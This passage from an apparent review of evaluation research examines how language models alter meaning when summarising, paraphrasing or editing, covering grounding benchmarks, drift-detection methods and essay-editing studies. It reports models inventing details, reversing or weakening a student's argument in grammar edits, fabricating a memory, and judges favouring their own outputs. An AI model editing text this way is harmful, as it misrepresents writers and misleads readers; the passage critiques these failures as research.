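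Some of BRIO's errors may have come from the experiment's procedure. For about 30% of the BBC articles, BRIO first produced something useless, such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". The researchers then looked for a better summary among its other outputs. If they found none, they deleted the article's first sentence and tried again, which often led to false statements. In ordinary use, BRIO would have produced more useless summaries and perhaps fewer false ones.

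Even so, BRIO seems to have learned a fault from its training data, as Control-T5 did in sentence simplification. Goyal and colleagues expect that a model fine-tuned on a large set of good summaries could outperform GPT-3.

GPT-3's summaries could also change the meaning of the source. Goyal and colleagues rarely found factual errors in them, but one of their examples contains a change that they don't mention. The article is about classified documents at Donald Trump's home, and GPT-3 had to write a summary focused on William Barr, a former attorney general. According to the article, Barr had repeatedly questioned what Trump was doing with the material. The article's next sentence mentions speculation that Trump wanted it as a keepsake or as leverage in a business deal, without naming anyone who speculated. GPT-3's summary describes Barr himself as "speculating" that Trump may have wanted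 it for "personal gain". Goyal and colleagues present this summary as typical of GPT-3's quality and praise it for giving the context first.

### Scores that compare the summary with the article

If references are the problem, a score can compare the summary with the article instead. Goyal and colleagues tried five automatic scores of this kind, all meant to detect false statements. Two generate questions and check whether the summary and the article give the same answers. The other three are based on entailment.

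GPT-3 came last on four of the five scores for the CNN articles, and first on four of them for XSum. These scores may partly reward copying. In the human study, GPT-3 reused less of the article's wording than BRIO on CNN and more on the BBC articles. About 41% of the two-word sequences in GPT-3's CNN summaries did not appear in the article, compared with 36% for BRIO. For the BBC articles, the figures were 42% for GPT-3 and 61% for BRIO. But BRIO probably made more errors than GPT-3 on the BBC articles, so GPT-3's first place on XSum may be deserved.

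Some of these scores also depend on references indirectly, because their developers trained them on reference summaries as examples of correct output. They are therefore likely to favour the style of those summaries even when no reference is provided.

### How a grounding benchmark works

More recent benchmarks use an LLM judge to do the checking. One of the best documented is FACTS Grounding, which researchers at Google introduced with 1,719 prompts in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Half of the prompts are private so that developers can't tune their models to them. Each prompt contains a document, a request about it and an instruction to use only the document. The documents average 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest has 32,000. The requests include questions, summaries and document rewriting. The models are prompted zero-shot,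 and there are no reference answers.

In one version of the judge's instructions, the judge labels each sentence of the response as supported, unsupported, contradicted or not in need of support. In the sample document, apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. "Bananas are green" contradicts the document, "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support. The judge may use general knowledge only if it is trivial.

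A response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim, so the score is the percentage of responses with none. That percentage can be low even if unsupported claims are rare. If each response makes 20 claims and each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, only about 67% of responses will pass.

A true claim also fails if it is not in the document, so the rewrite about food groups would not pass.

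These rules check only whether the document entails the response, so a model could do well by writing very little. Asked for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it could respond that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports this answer, but the answer gives no reasons. The judges therefore also decide whether a response adequately addresses the request, and count it as a failure if it doesn't.

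In the first version of the benchmark, this rule made little difference, lowering the models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points and swapping the top two. One reason is that a response was disqualified only if all three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) rejected it. In a test on 450 responses, each judge alone seems to have missed 63% to 81% of the inadequate ones. If so, requiring all three to agree would miss at least 81% of them. The rule may catch refusals and empty answers, but probably not a summary that leaves out one important point.

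### Scores for the models of late 2025

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the prompts but replaced the judges with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are some of the scores from December 2025, in percent, with a margin of error of 2 to 3 points:

| Model | Responses that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
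| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 |

An experimental release of Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best score in the first version, 83.6. The judges and their instructions have since changed, so the lower scores don't mean that models have got worse.

Newer models in the table do not always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it came first in the whole FACTS suite, which also tests general knowledge, web search and questions about images. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. The score penalises both unsupported claims and inadequate answers, so it is unclear which caused the drop. These models all date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, but these results give no reason to assume that a more capable model will stick more closely to a document.

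GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded their own responses. In the first version, models rated their own outputs about 3% higher than those of other models. A bias of that size could reorder the models in second to fourth place, which are less than a point apart, but could not explain the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

#### How many of the failures are real?

Cheng and colleagues tested the new judges on 320 responses that people had also checked. The published accuracy figures imply these counts:

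| Judge | Unsupported responses caught | Supported responses wrongly failed | Share of all responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 0 | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 77% |

(The first row treats the human verdicts as correct.)

GPT-5 rejected 115 responses, 69 of which people had accepted. The two judges passed 70% of the responses on average, while people passed 79%. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 69.0 therefore doesn't mean that 31% of its responses contained unsupported claims.

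If the judges wrongly failed supported responses this often for every model, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only about 78. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 74.2, would be close to that limit.

This estimate is rough, because the judges' error rates must vary between models. At the rates in the table, a model whose responses were all unsupported would still pass 42% of the time, yet o3 scored lower than that, at 36.2. Perhaps the judges catch more of o3's errors, or disqualify many of its answers as inadequate. The human raters may also have missed some errors that the judges found. The benchmark is more useful for ranking models whose scores are far apart than for estimating how often any of them makes things up.

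### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells a tool for detecting unsupported content in AI output, runs a leaderboard that tests only summarisation. In late 2025 it launched a harder version with more than 7,700 articles from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Each model gets a zero-shot prompt to summarise an article using only the information in it, without inferring anything. The summary must keep the article's tone and be no more than a fifth of its length.

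Vectara scores each summary between 0 and 1 with its own detector, HHEM, and counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination, the usual term for content that a model makes up. Models may refuse to summarise an article that is unreadable or has too little content. Refusals don't count as hallucinations, but Vectara reports how often each model answers, and its chart of the best results leaves out models that answered less than 95% of the time. Vague summaries still count as answers, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by writing them. Vectara also lists the average length of the summaries, which gives some indication of this.

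At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Vectara notes that these are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Such models may more often draw conclusions that the article doesn't state. Alternatively, smaller models may copy more of the wording and the detector may favour copying, as some older scores seem to have done. The launch results don't show which explanation is right.

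Hallucination rates were higher for longer and more complex articles. The articles are not public. Vectara sells a tool to correct hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they are common.

Another leaderboard uses FaithJudge, an LLM judge that sees examples of errors that people have marked in other outputs. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates for models up to mid-2025, from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Some models appear on more than one leaderboard, and their failure rates differ widely, in percent:

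| Model | FACTS Grounding, version 2 | Vectara, late 2025 | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.1 | not reported at launch | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8 | not reported at launch | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.4 | not reported at launch | 11.9 |
| GPT-5 | 30.4 | above 10 | not listed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.0 | 13.6 | not listed |

FACTS Grounding requires long responses, fails them for a single unsupported claim and also counts inadequate answers, all of which raise its failure rates. A claim that a model "hallucinates 6% of the time" therefore means little unless the benchmark is named. Model rankings are more consistent across benchmarks than failure rates are. On both FACTS Grounding and FaithJudge, GPT-4.1 failed about twice as often as the two Gemini 2.5 models.

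### Summaries that claim too much

A summary has to leave things out, and this can make its claims too broad. Scientific findings are especially vulnerable because so much of their meaning is in the qualifiers. Take this made-up source: "In a 12-week trial of 60 adults with mild asthma, the inhaler reduced night-time attacks in most patients." Here is how four rewrites should fare:

| Rewrite | Supported by the source? | Good summary? | Good paraphrase? |
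|---|---|---|---|
| "In a trial, the inhaler reduced night-time attacks in most adults with mild asthma." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Researchers tested an inhaler on adults with asthma." | Yes | No | No |
| "The inhaler reduces night-time attacks in people with asthma." | No | No | No |
| The source, plus "Asthma narrows the airways." | No | No | No |

The first rewrite leaves out the length of the trial and the number of patients. This is fine in a summary, but a paraphrase should keep both. The second rewrite leaves out the result. A grounding check alone would pass it, but a check for adequate answers should reject it if the judges notice the omission.

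The third rewrite looks like an ordinary summary, but it overgeneralises the source's claim. It leaves out the trial, the word "most" and the mild form of the disease. It also changes "reduced" to "reduces", which turns a result about these patients into a claim about patients in general. A summary can leave out a whole claim, but it must keep the limits that make its remaining claims true.

In principle, a grounding benchmark should catch this kind of error, since the source doesn't support the broader claim. But neither FACTS Grounding nor Vectara reports overgeneralisation separately from other unsupported content, so it is unclear how often their judges catch it. Belem and colleagues found a similar tendency outside summarisation, when models paraphrased or restyled single sentences.

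The fourth rewrite adds a true explanation. A strict grounding check would fail it unless the judge considers the fact trivial.

### What carries over to other rewriting tasks

The results on added claims are the most applicable to rewriting, because an invented detail is just as wrong in a paraphrase or a grammar correction as in a summary, and the same check against the source can find it. The failure rates do not carry over. Someone who wants a paragraph corrected gives the model a short text and expects most of the wording back, so the model has fewer opportunities to make things up than in a long answer about a 30-page document. FACTS Grounding includes some document rewriting, but its published scores combine all the tasks.

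Summarisation results on lost content carry over poorly to paraphrasing. One of the CNN articles in the study by Goyal and colleagues reports that mortgage rates had slipped to 5.09%, still far above the 2.99% of a year earlier, and that high rates and high house prices were making homes hard to afford. GPT-3's summary leaves out both figures and gives only the rates as the reason. Few readers would object to the missing figures in a three-sentence summary. In a paraphrase, losing the figures and half of the explanation would be serious, but a grounding check might still pass the text because the article supports most of what remains.

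Paraphrases and corrections also need a check in the other direction, for claims in the source that the rewrite doesn't support. None of these leaderboards includes this check, so a model's rank doesn't indicate whether it will keep everything in a text it rewrites.

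## How can drift be detected without a reference?

Reference-free checks compare an output directly with its source. They can catch invented facts, contradictions and lost claims, but the general-purpose tools tested so far miss many errors or raise many false alarms. Classifiers trained to detect one narrow kind of error do better. Researchers usually measure these checks against human judgment, yet even experts often disagree about whether a small change in wording changes the meaning.

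### Human marking

In the most thorough method, a person reads the source and the rewrite side by side, marks every span that changed, and names the kind of change. This can catch any type of drift and shows where it is. It is slow because the reader has to match spans between the two texts, which gets harder as the texts get longer.

For that reason, the researchers behind *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* had people label whole sentences instead. Ten annotators checked 2,659 sentences that various language models had simplified for the 2024 edition of SimpleText, an annual competition on making scientific texts easier to read. They chose from 14 kinds of error. Seven concern broken language or formatting, and these are the others:

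| Error | What went wrong | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of informative content | Important information is missing | 19.6% |
| Out-of-scope generation | The output adds unneeded material | 15.7% |
| Faithfulness error | The output contradicts the source | 13.5% |
| Overgeneralisation | A claim loses its limits | 11.5% |
| Topic shift | The output is about something else | 5.7% |
| Overspecification | A broad term becomes a narrower one | 5.1% |
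| Factuality error | The output contradicts general knowledge | 0.9% |

Only 31% of the sentences had no errors. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are out of date, but the labels are still useful for testing automatic checks.

The guidelines count lost qualifiers as overgeneralisation. In one example, the source limits a benefit of aspirin to patients over 50, and the simplification drops the age limit. The guidelines list the same example under loss of informative content, so two careful annotators could label the same fault differently.

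The paper tests several automatic tools against these labels. Its main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a tool rates a random faulty sentence as more suspicious than a random error-free one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1.

| Tool | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | Classifier trained on artificial errors in summaries | 0.68 |
| FEQA | Question answering | 0.52 |
| QAGS | Question answering | 0.51 |
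| FactAcc | Extracting facts and comparing them | 0.44 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of word vectors | 0.23 |

BERTScore's result of 0.23 is so far below 0.5 that it ranks errors fairly well in reverse, though the paper takes the result as a sign of poor ranking. The researchers probably treated a high BERTScore as a sign of error, when high similarity should suggest the opposite. Reversed, the result would be 0.77, the best in the table. Some of that may come from sentences that the models barely changed, which have high similarity and few errors. The labels also include grammar and formatting faults, so none of these figures measures drift detection alone.

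### Two-way entailment

An entailment classifier can check a rewrite in both directions. Suppose a housing report contains the sentence "Most of the flats have new boilers, and rents rose by 4% in May." An ideal classifier would give these results:

| Output | Follows from source? | Source follows from it? | Edit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| "The flats have new boilers, and rents rose by 4% in May." | No | Yes | 0.14 |
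| "Most of the flats have new boilers, and rents rose by 4%." | Yes | No | 0.14 |
| "In May, rents rose by 4%. Most of the flats have new boilers." | Yes | Yes | 0.93 |

Dropping "most of" strengthens the claim to cover all the flats, so the output no longer follows from the source. Dropping "in May" weakens the claim, so the output still follows from the source, but the source no longer follows from the output. A one-way check would miss one of these errors.

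An unchanged copy of the source gets a perfect entailment score because every text follows from itself. A model could therefore top an entailment ranking by returning its input unchanged, so the scores need to be read together with the edit ratio. High entailment in both directions suggests that the meaning survived, and the edit ratio shows whether the model rewrote anything. A ratio of 0 is a failure if the task was to simplify a difficult sentence, but it is the right result if the task was to correct a sentence that had no errors.

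In *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track*, Condrey (2026) uses few-shot prompts to have a model write five simplifications of each English sentence, then picks the best with a formula that penalises exact copies. The formula gives the most weight to keeping the source's words, so without the penalty a copy could easily score highest.

With real classifiers, one missing word may hardly affect the score of a long passage. Long sources are also difficult because many classifiers can process only a limited amount of text. Marturi and Elwazzan (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches*, cut each source into overlapping passages of 100 words and kept the highest entailment score. This method may give a low score to a faithful sentence that combines facts from distant parts of the source, because no single passage supports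 all of it.

### Checking claim by claim

Another approach is to split the rewrite into separate claims and look for each one in the source, and then do the same in reverse. For the rewrite that dropped "most of", the result should be:

| Claim | Taken from | Supported by the other text? |
|---|---|---|
| The flats have new boilers | Rewrite | No, only most of them do |
| Rents rose by 4% in May | Rewrite | Yes |
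| Most of the flats have new boilers | Source | Yes |
| Rents rose by 4% in May | Source | Yes |

This gives the same verdict as two-way entailment but also shows which claim is wrong. In a long text, a single bad claim is easier to find this way than from one overall score.

The method depends on how well the program splits the text. If it shortens the source's claim to "flats have new boilers", comparing the two lists will not reveal the missing "most of". Splitting can also lose the connection between claims, such as the causal link that the "study sim" rewrite dropped. The comparison would detect that loss only if the program listed the link as a separate claim.

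FactAcc automates this approach by looking for names and the relations between them. Its AUROC of 0.44 is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and reversing its scores would only raise it to 0.56. LLM judges can handle more kinds of claims, but they also make many errors, as GPT-5 did in Google's grounding tests.

### Asking both texts the same questions

Question-answering checks generate questions about one text, answer them from both texts and compare the answers. In the boiler example, "How many of the flats have new boilers?" would reveal the error, because the source gives "most" and the rewrite implies "all". But "What do the flats have?" gives "new boilers" both times. The method finds an error only if one of the questions is about the detail that changed, and it can raise a false alarm when two correct answers are worded differently.

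FEQA and QAGS, both several years old, did hardly better than guessing on the SimpleText labels. In their work on JUDGEBERT, Beauchemin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 between scores from QuestEval, a similar tool, and law students' ratings of simplified French insurance clauses. The version they used relies on an English model, so this result is weak evidence of how the method would do with a suitable one. Newer models can presumably write better questions, but these results don't show whether that is enough.

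### Embedding similarity

Another check compares embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) of the source and the output, as Mukherjee and colleagues did for style transfer. It is fast and good at spotting output on a completely different topic, but much worse at catching small changes with large consequences, such as a dropped "not" or a wrong number, because the two texts are still about the same thing.

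On the insurance clauses, scores from an English embedding model had a correlation of only 0.13 with the students' ratings. The correlation for a multilingual model was lower, at 0.06, so language mismatch can't fully explain the poor results. Nearly all of these simplifications probably stayed on topic, so the method had little to detect.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge can compare the output with the source using a rubric, a list of criteria. Marturi and Elwazzan used a few-shot prompt to have Llama 3.3 70B score sentences from 0 to 1 for unsupported content, overgeneralisation, contradiction and vagueness. A rubric can also specify what the task permits, such as leaving out minor details, which an entailment classifier cannot take into account.

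A verdict of "same meaning" is more informative when the wording has changed a lot. Tran (2026) makes this point in *perturber*, about a tool that alters prompts in supposedly harmless ways, such as adding typos or rephrasing. A Llama judge compared 313 pairs of original and altered texts. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.57 with embedding similarity and −0.37 with the amount of editing. Tran concludes that edit distance adds more to the judge's verdict than embedding similarity does. The paper describes the verdicts and the amount of editing as nearly independent, but a correlation of −0.37 is too strong for that, even though it is weaker than 0.57.

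On average, the judge could tell the two kinds of alteration apart. It labelled 67% of the supposedly harmless alterations as having the same meaning, compared with 15% of those designed to change the content. But in one sample pair that it accepted, the original is "What is the capital of France" and the rewrite begins "Why did the capital of France". The paper cuts the rewrite short, but a question that starts like this can hardly have the same meaning.

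The tone of a text can also affect a judge. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* tested 11 open-weight models on checking scientific claims against tables and figures, after gpt-oss-120b had reworded the claims with zero-shot prompts. Cautious wording made all 11 models more likely to accept claims that the evidence contradicted, by 2 to 9 percentage points. Inserting a single cautious word raised the probability by 1 to 4 points.

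Some of this is reasonable, since a weaker claim is easier to support. But when the researchers repeated the analysis for one of the models without rewrites that put a hedge before a number or comparison, the effect remained. Wording meant to impress reviewers instead made six of the models significantly less likely to accept claims that the evidence supported. These shifts rarely changed the final verdict, because most models were already close to certain. They could matter more in borderline cases, which are common when the question is whether a rewrite has drifted.

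Judges may also favour their own output, as models did in Google's grounding benchmark and GPT-5-Chat seemed to do in the Phi Silica study. Using a judge from a different model family than the rewriter should reduce this bias.

### Legal meaning

General-purpose checks can miss changes that only a specialist would notice. Beauchemin and colleagues fine-tuned JUDGEBERT, a small French model, on the law students' ratings to predict whether a simplified insurance clause still conveys the legal details and exceptions.

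The students used a ten-point scale. They first chose a range: 7 to 10 for accurate, 2 to 6 for imprecise, or 1 for plainly wrong. They then started at the top of that range and took off one point for each invented fact, omission, mismatch with the source or inconsistent use of a term. Within a range, leaving out the maximum amount of cover therefore lowered the score by one point, the same as switching between two terms for the same thing.

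On clauses it had not seen in training, JUDGEBERT's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the students' average rating, compared with 0.46 for BERTScore, the best of the existing metrics. A second version of JUDGEBERT reached 0.97, but only when the test data included easy pairs of identical or unrelated sentences, so 0.74 is the fairer figure. The first version never gave two identical sentences full marks or two unrelated ones a score near zero. JUDGEBERT could do either only after training on such pairs.

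Beauchemin and colleagues report that JUDGEBERT never scored a clause higher than the students did in any of ten training runs. This may be an error in the calculation, because a model trained to predict average ratings should sometimes score too high and sometimes too low. If the result is real, JUDGEBERT is consistently too strict, which is safer in legal work than being too lenient. Either way, it was trained on only a few hundred insurance clauses from Quebec, and nobody has shown that it works on other contracts.

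### Detection results from SimpleText

The 2025 SimpleText competition included a task to find "spurious" sentences, which contain information that is not in the source. F1 scores reached 0.99, but the labels came from a program rather than from people. As Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2*, the program matched the words of each sentence with the source and labelled the sentence spurious if more than 10% had no match. This rule labels a faithful paraphrase spurious if it uses enough new words, and it doesn't detect when a sentence has lost its "not".

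About 90% of the test sentences were spurious by this definition, so flagging every sentence gives an F1 of 0.95. The false alarms are more informative. These are results for systems that had access to the source:

| Method | Spurious sentences caught | Other sentences wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuned cross-encoder | 99% | about 9% | 0.99 |
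| Fine-tuned BERT classifier | 98% | about 67% | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as a judge, few-shot | 76% | about 40% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 71% | about 33% | 0.81 |
| Entailment, from source to output only | 31% | about 25% | 0.46 |

(The false-alarm rates are estimates based on the other published scores.)

*AIIRLab Systems for CLEF 2025 SimpleText* (Largey, Wu and Mansouri, 2025) describes the cross-encoder, a classifier that reads the source and the output together. The cross-encoder's result shows that a trained model can learn the word-matching rule very well. Marturi and Elwazzan's BERT classifier never reads the source, even in this version of the task, so it can't check faithfulness. Its F1 is still far higher than those of the two prompted models. Entailment does badly partly because it is supposed to accept faithful paraphrases, which the labels count as spurious.

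A separate task used the human labels on the 2,659 sentences, and the scores were much lower. The best system, which combined a fine-tuned classifier with Llama, had an F1 of 0.76 for recognising error-free sentences, but only 0.30 for the group of errors that includes contradictions of the source and 0.37 for the group that includes overgeneralisation and lost content. The competitors' training data contained artificial errors, which may not have prepared their systems well for real ones.

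The 2026 competition used five categories of error: leaked instructions, ungrounded injection, generation failure, repetitive content and grounded overgeneration. None covers a lost claim or a dropped qualifier, so a perfect score would not show that a system can detect either. Condrey fine-tuned a classifier on 350,000 pairs of a source and a sentence. It reached a document-level F1 of 0.81 for detecting errors of any type, and the best team reached 0.82. Condrey's classifier had scored 0.92 on the development data, and a simpler version fell further, from 0.87 to 0.70. Such a detector will probably do worse on new material than its development score suggests.

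### How well do people agree?

Researchers usually test these tools against human judgments, which are themselves unreliable, as the study of rewritten scientific claims shows. Its four judges, all of whom co-wrote the paper, saw each original next to its rewrite, with the changed words highlighted. They made 391 judgments on 282 claims and found the meaning unchanged in 81.8% of them overall, ranging from 74.5% for rewrites meant to impress reviewers to 90.0% for those with a single decorative word added.

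Two researchers judged 109 of the claims, and they agreed on 78.9% of them. That sounds high, but most rewrites kept the meaning, so two people who nearly always answer "same" will often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For these claims, 83% of the answers were "same" and 17% were "changed". Two people answering at random in those proportions would agree 0.83 × 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.17 = 72% of the time. The observed agreement was 78.9%, so kappa is (0.789 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.25.

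The paper attributes the low kappa largely to the imbalance between the two answers and also reports Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to that imbalance. Its value of 0.71 suggests substantial agreement. But the published figures imply that both researchers answered "same" for 79 claims and "changed" for only 7, and disagreed about the other 23. When one researcher saw a change, the other agreed 38% of the time. This low agreement about changes matters more for detecting drift than their agreement on the many harmless rewrites.

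The guidelines give a useful test for difficult cases, which is whether any evidence could support one version of the claim but not the other. Under this test, changing "20%" to "approximately 20%" alters the meaning. But the guidelines treat changing "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms" as only a shift in tone. If a method wins on average but loses in some comparisons, the first wording is false and the second could still be true, so by the guidelines' own test this change also seems to alter the meaning.

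The 81.8% is probably also too high for cautious rewrites in general. For the two cautious styles, the researchers excluded rewrites that placed a hedge before a number or comparison, about a quarter of the total. Many of those would have counted as changes.

Agreement was also low in the other studies. The law students gave the same score only 26% of the time, and their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.10. Five annotators of the SimpleText errors had a kappa of 0.34 for whether a sentence was error-free and 0.02 for whether it had an information error, a category that includes contradictions of the source. When a few sentences appeared twice, one annotator gave consistent answers only 56% of the time. So a tool that disagrees with a single annotator is not necessarily wrong.

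### A workable combination

The weaknesses of these methods differ, so it makes sense to combine them:

1. Calculate the edit ratio and compare the lengths of the two texts. This finds copies, padding and large cuts.
2. List the numbers, names, negations and qualifiers in both texts and look for differences. A simple program can do this and would catch a changed figure or a dropped "most".
3. Split both texts into claims, and have an LLM judge from a different model family look for each claim in the other text. In a summary, most missing source claims can be ignored.
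4. Have a person read the flagged passages and a random sample of the others.

Vendeville and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which a program filters out sentences it classifies as error-free and people check a sample of the rest. This saves work but doesn't show how many faulty sentences the program removed by mistake. People could estimate that number by also checking a sample of the removed sentences.

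Some drift would still get past the checks. A rewrite can keep every claim but change what caused what, or give a minor point more weight than a major one. It can also replace a technical term with an everyday word that has a different meaning in law or medicine. These studies mostly tested the checks one at a time, so the error rate of the combination is unknown. For a contract or a medical leaflet, someone who knows the field should compare the entire rewrite with its source.

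## What happens when people have their own writing edited?

Models that edit people's essays and posts replace much of the wording, and they sometimes weaken or reverse the writer's opinion. The clearest evidence of these shifts in opinion comes from individual examples, because the large-scale measurements mostly use scores that style also affects. Models change a text far less when asked only to fix the grammar than when asked to rewrite or improve it. Most of the models in these studies are small or old, so it is unclear how often today's strongest models change the opinion a text expresses.

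### Student essays before and after

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' edits of 86 student essays with the students' own revisions. The university students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student drafted an argument for or against self-driving cars, then revised it after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Claude Haiku, using zero-shot prompts for five kinds of edit.

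| Kind of edit | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar length |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth |

The paper describes the minimal edits as "only necessary corrections", but the prompt contains no mention of corrections and no instruction to change as little as possible. The results for this prompt therefore show what models do when told to rewrite an essay, but don't show whether they can limit their changes.

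To measure changes in vocabulary, the researchers used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. If p and q are a word's shares of the two texts and m is the average of p and q, the standard formula, summed over all words, is:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The result is 0 if both texts use the same words equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. For two equally long texts that never repeat a word, it is the fraction of words that differ.

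The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku averaged 0.48 for general edits, and many of GPT-5 mini's edits scored above 0.7. With the minimal prompt, all three models averaged between 0.57 and 0.62, so Claude Haiku replaced more words in its "minimal" edits than in its general ones. (The paper calls these values distances, which may mean that it took the square root. They are therefore better for comparing editors than for estimating how many words changed.)

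The models also made the essays less personal. Their general edits reduced the frequency of pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased the frequency of adjectives by 57% to 90%, while the students' revisions typically changed each part of speech by less than 5%. Even with the minimal prompt, pronouns fell by 31% to 56%. Some of the lost pronouns were probably words like "it" and "they", which a model can replace with nouns without changing a claim. But changing "I believe the cars are unsafe" to "the cars are unsafe" presents an opinion as a fact.

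Emotional language also increased. Positive words became 37% to 54% more common and negative words 24% to 38% more common, both well short of the rough doubling that the paper's introduction mentions.

### Perks and cons

One of the grammar edits reverses the student's reasoning. The student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America is not ready for self-driving cars. In Claude Haiku's version, "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but America is still not ready. The model replaced "perks" and "cons" with formal words but put them in the wrong order. The comparison now favours the cars, so it no longer supports the conclusion.

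The edit also drops "perhaps", which makes the conclusion firmer, and adds that America is unready only until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The original sentence had no grammatical errors, so it needed no edits.

In the paper's sample essays, GPT-5 mini makes subtler changes. One student concluded that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help". The grammar edit weakens this to "likely", limits it to "the near term", and adds a recommendation to continue careful testing. The minimal edit replaces the verdict with the claim that the cars "present serious trade-offs".

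Another student described how some friends of a roommate hit a tree on a slippery road while driving to meet the student for a birthday celebration. The general edit adds "impaired driving judgment" as a partial cause, although the student mentioned only the state of the road. In the expansion edit, the student remembers "how ordinary that trip felt—laughing, distracted, in a rush", but the student wasn't in the car. The model was asked to add detail for this edit, but that hardly justifies making up a memory.

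Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently change the writer's conclusion, even in grammar edits. They give examples but don't report how many of the 86 essays ended up with a different conclusion. They also chose the sample essays to show a range of writing styles, so we can't estimate a rate from the errors in them.

### The expert's comments

The expert comments make the results for grammar edits harder to interpret because they included advice on claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A model that received this advice along with an instruction to revise for grammar had two conflicting requests, so if it strengthened an argument, it may have been following the expert's advice.

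The researchers also ran the prompts without the comments and measured how far each edit moved an essay's embedding. With one embedding model, grammar edits made without the comments moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013. With the comments, Gemini 2.5 Flash's edits moved them by 0.033 and GPT-5 mini's by 0.042, about three times as far.

Measured with a second embedding model, grammar edits moved the essays much less than minimal edits did. Without comments, grammar edits by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini moved the essays by 0.039 and 0.051, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 for their minimal edits. The fairly small effect of the grammar edits fits the human ratings of grammar corrections, in which most excess edits left the meaning intact.

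The comparison with the students is fair in that they had received the same comments. But some may have changed little because revising is work and they wanted to finish, so the students' small revisions don't necessarily show that they took more care over the meaning.

### Writing with a model

The same paper includes a trial with 100 people, which is easy to confuse with the editing study. Each participant wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to write unaided and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use as they liked. In the group with access, 28 people generated little or no text with it and 27 used it heavily.

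Among the heavy users, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people who wrote unaided. This increase is relative, so if 20 of 100 unaided essays had been neutral, about 34 of 100 essays by heavy users would have been. GPT-4o, an LLM, classified the essays.

The trial doesn't measure meaning drift, because there was no original text for the model to change. It also doesn't prove that the model made people neutral. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it, and people without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. Heavy users reported that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with their essays as unaided writers were with theirs.

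### Posts on contested topics

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether models shift opinions even when told to keep the meaning. Nine models edited old Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Eight have downloadable weights, and the ninth is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The zero-shot prompts asked the model to improve the post, make it more engaging or make it more polished, and a separate instruction told it to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

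The researchers scored the opinion in each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour):

1. An embedding model turns posts that people have labelled by opinion into vectors. The researchers average the vectors of the supporting posts and, separately, those of the opposing posts.
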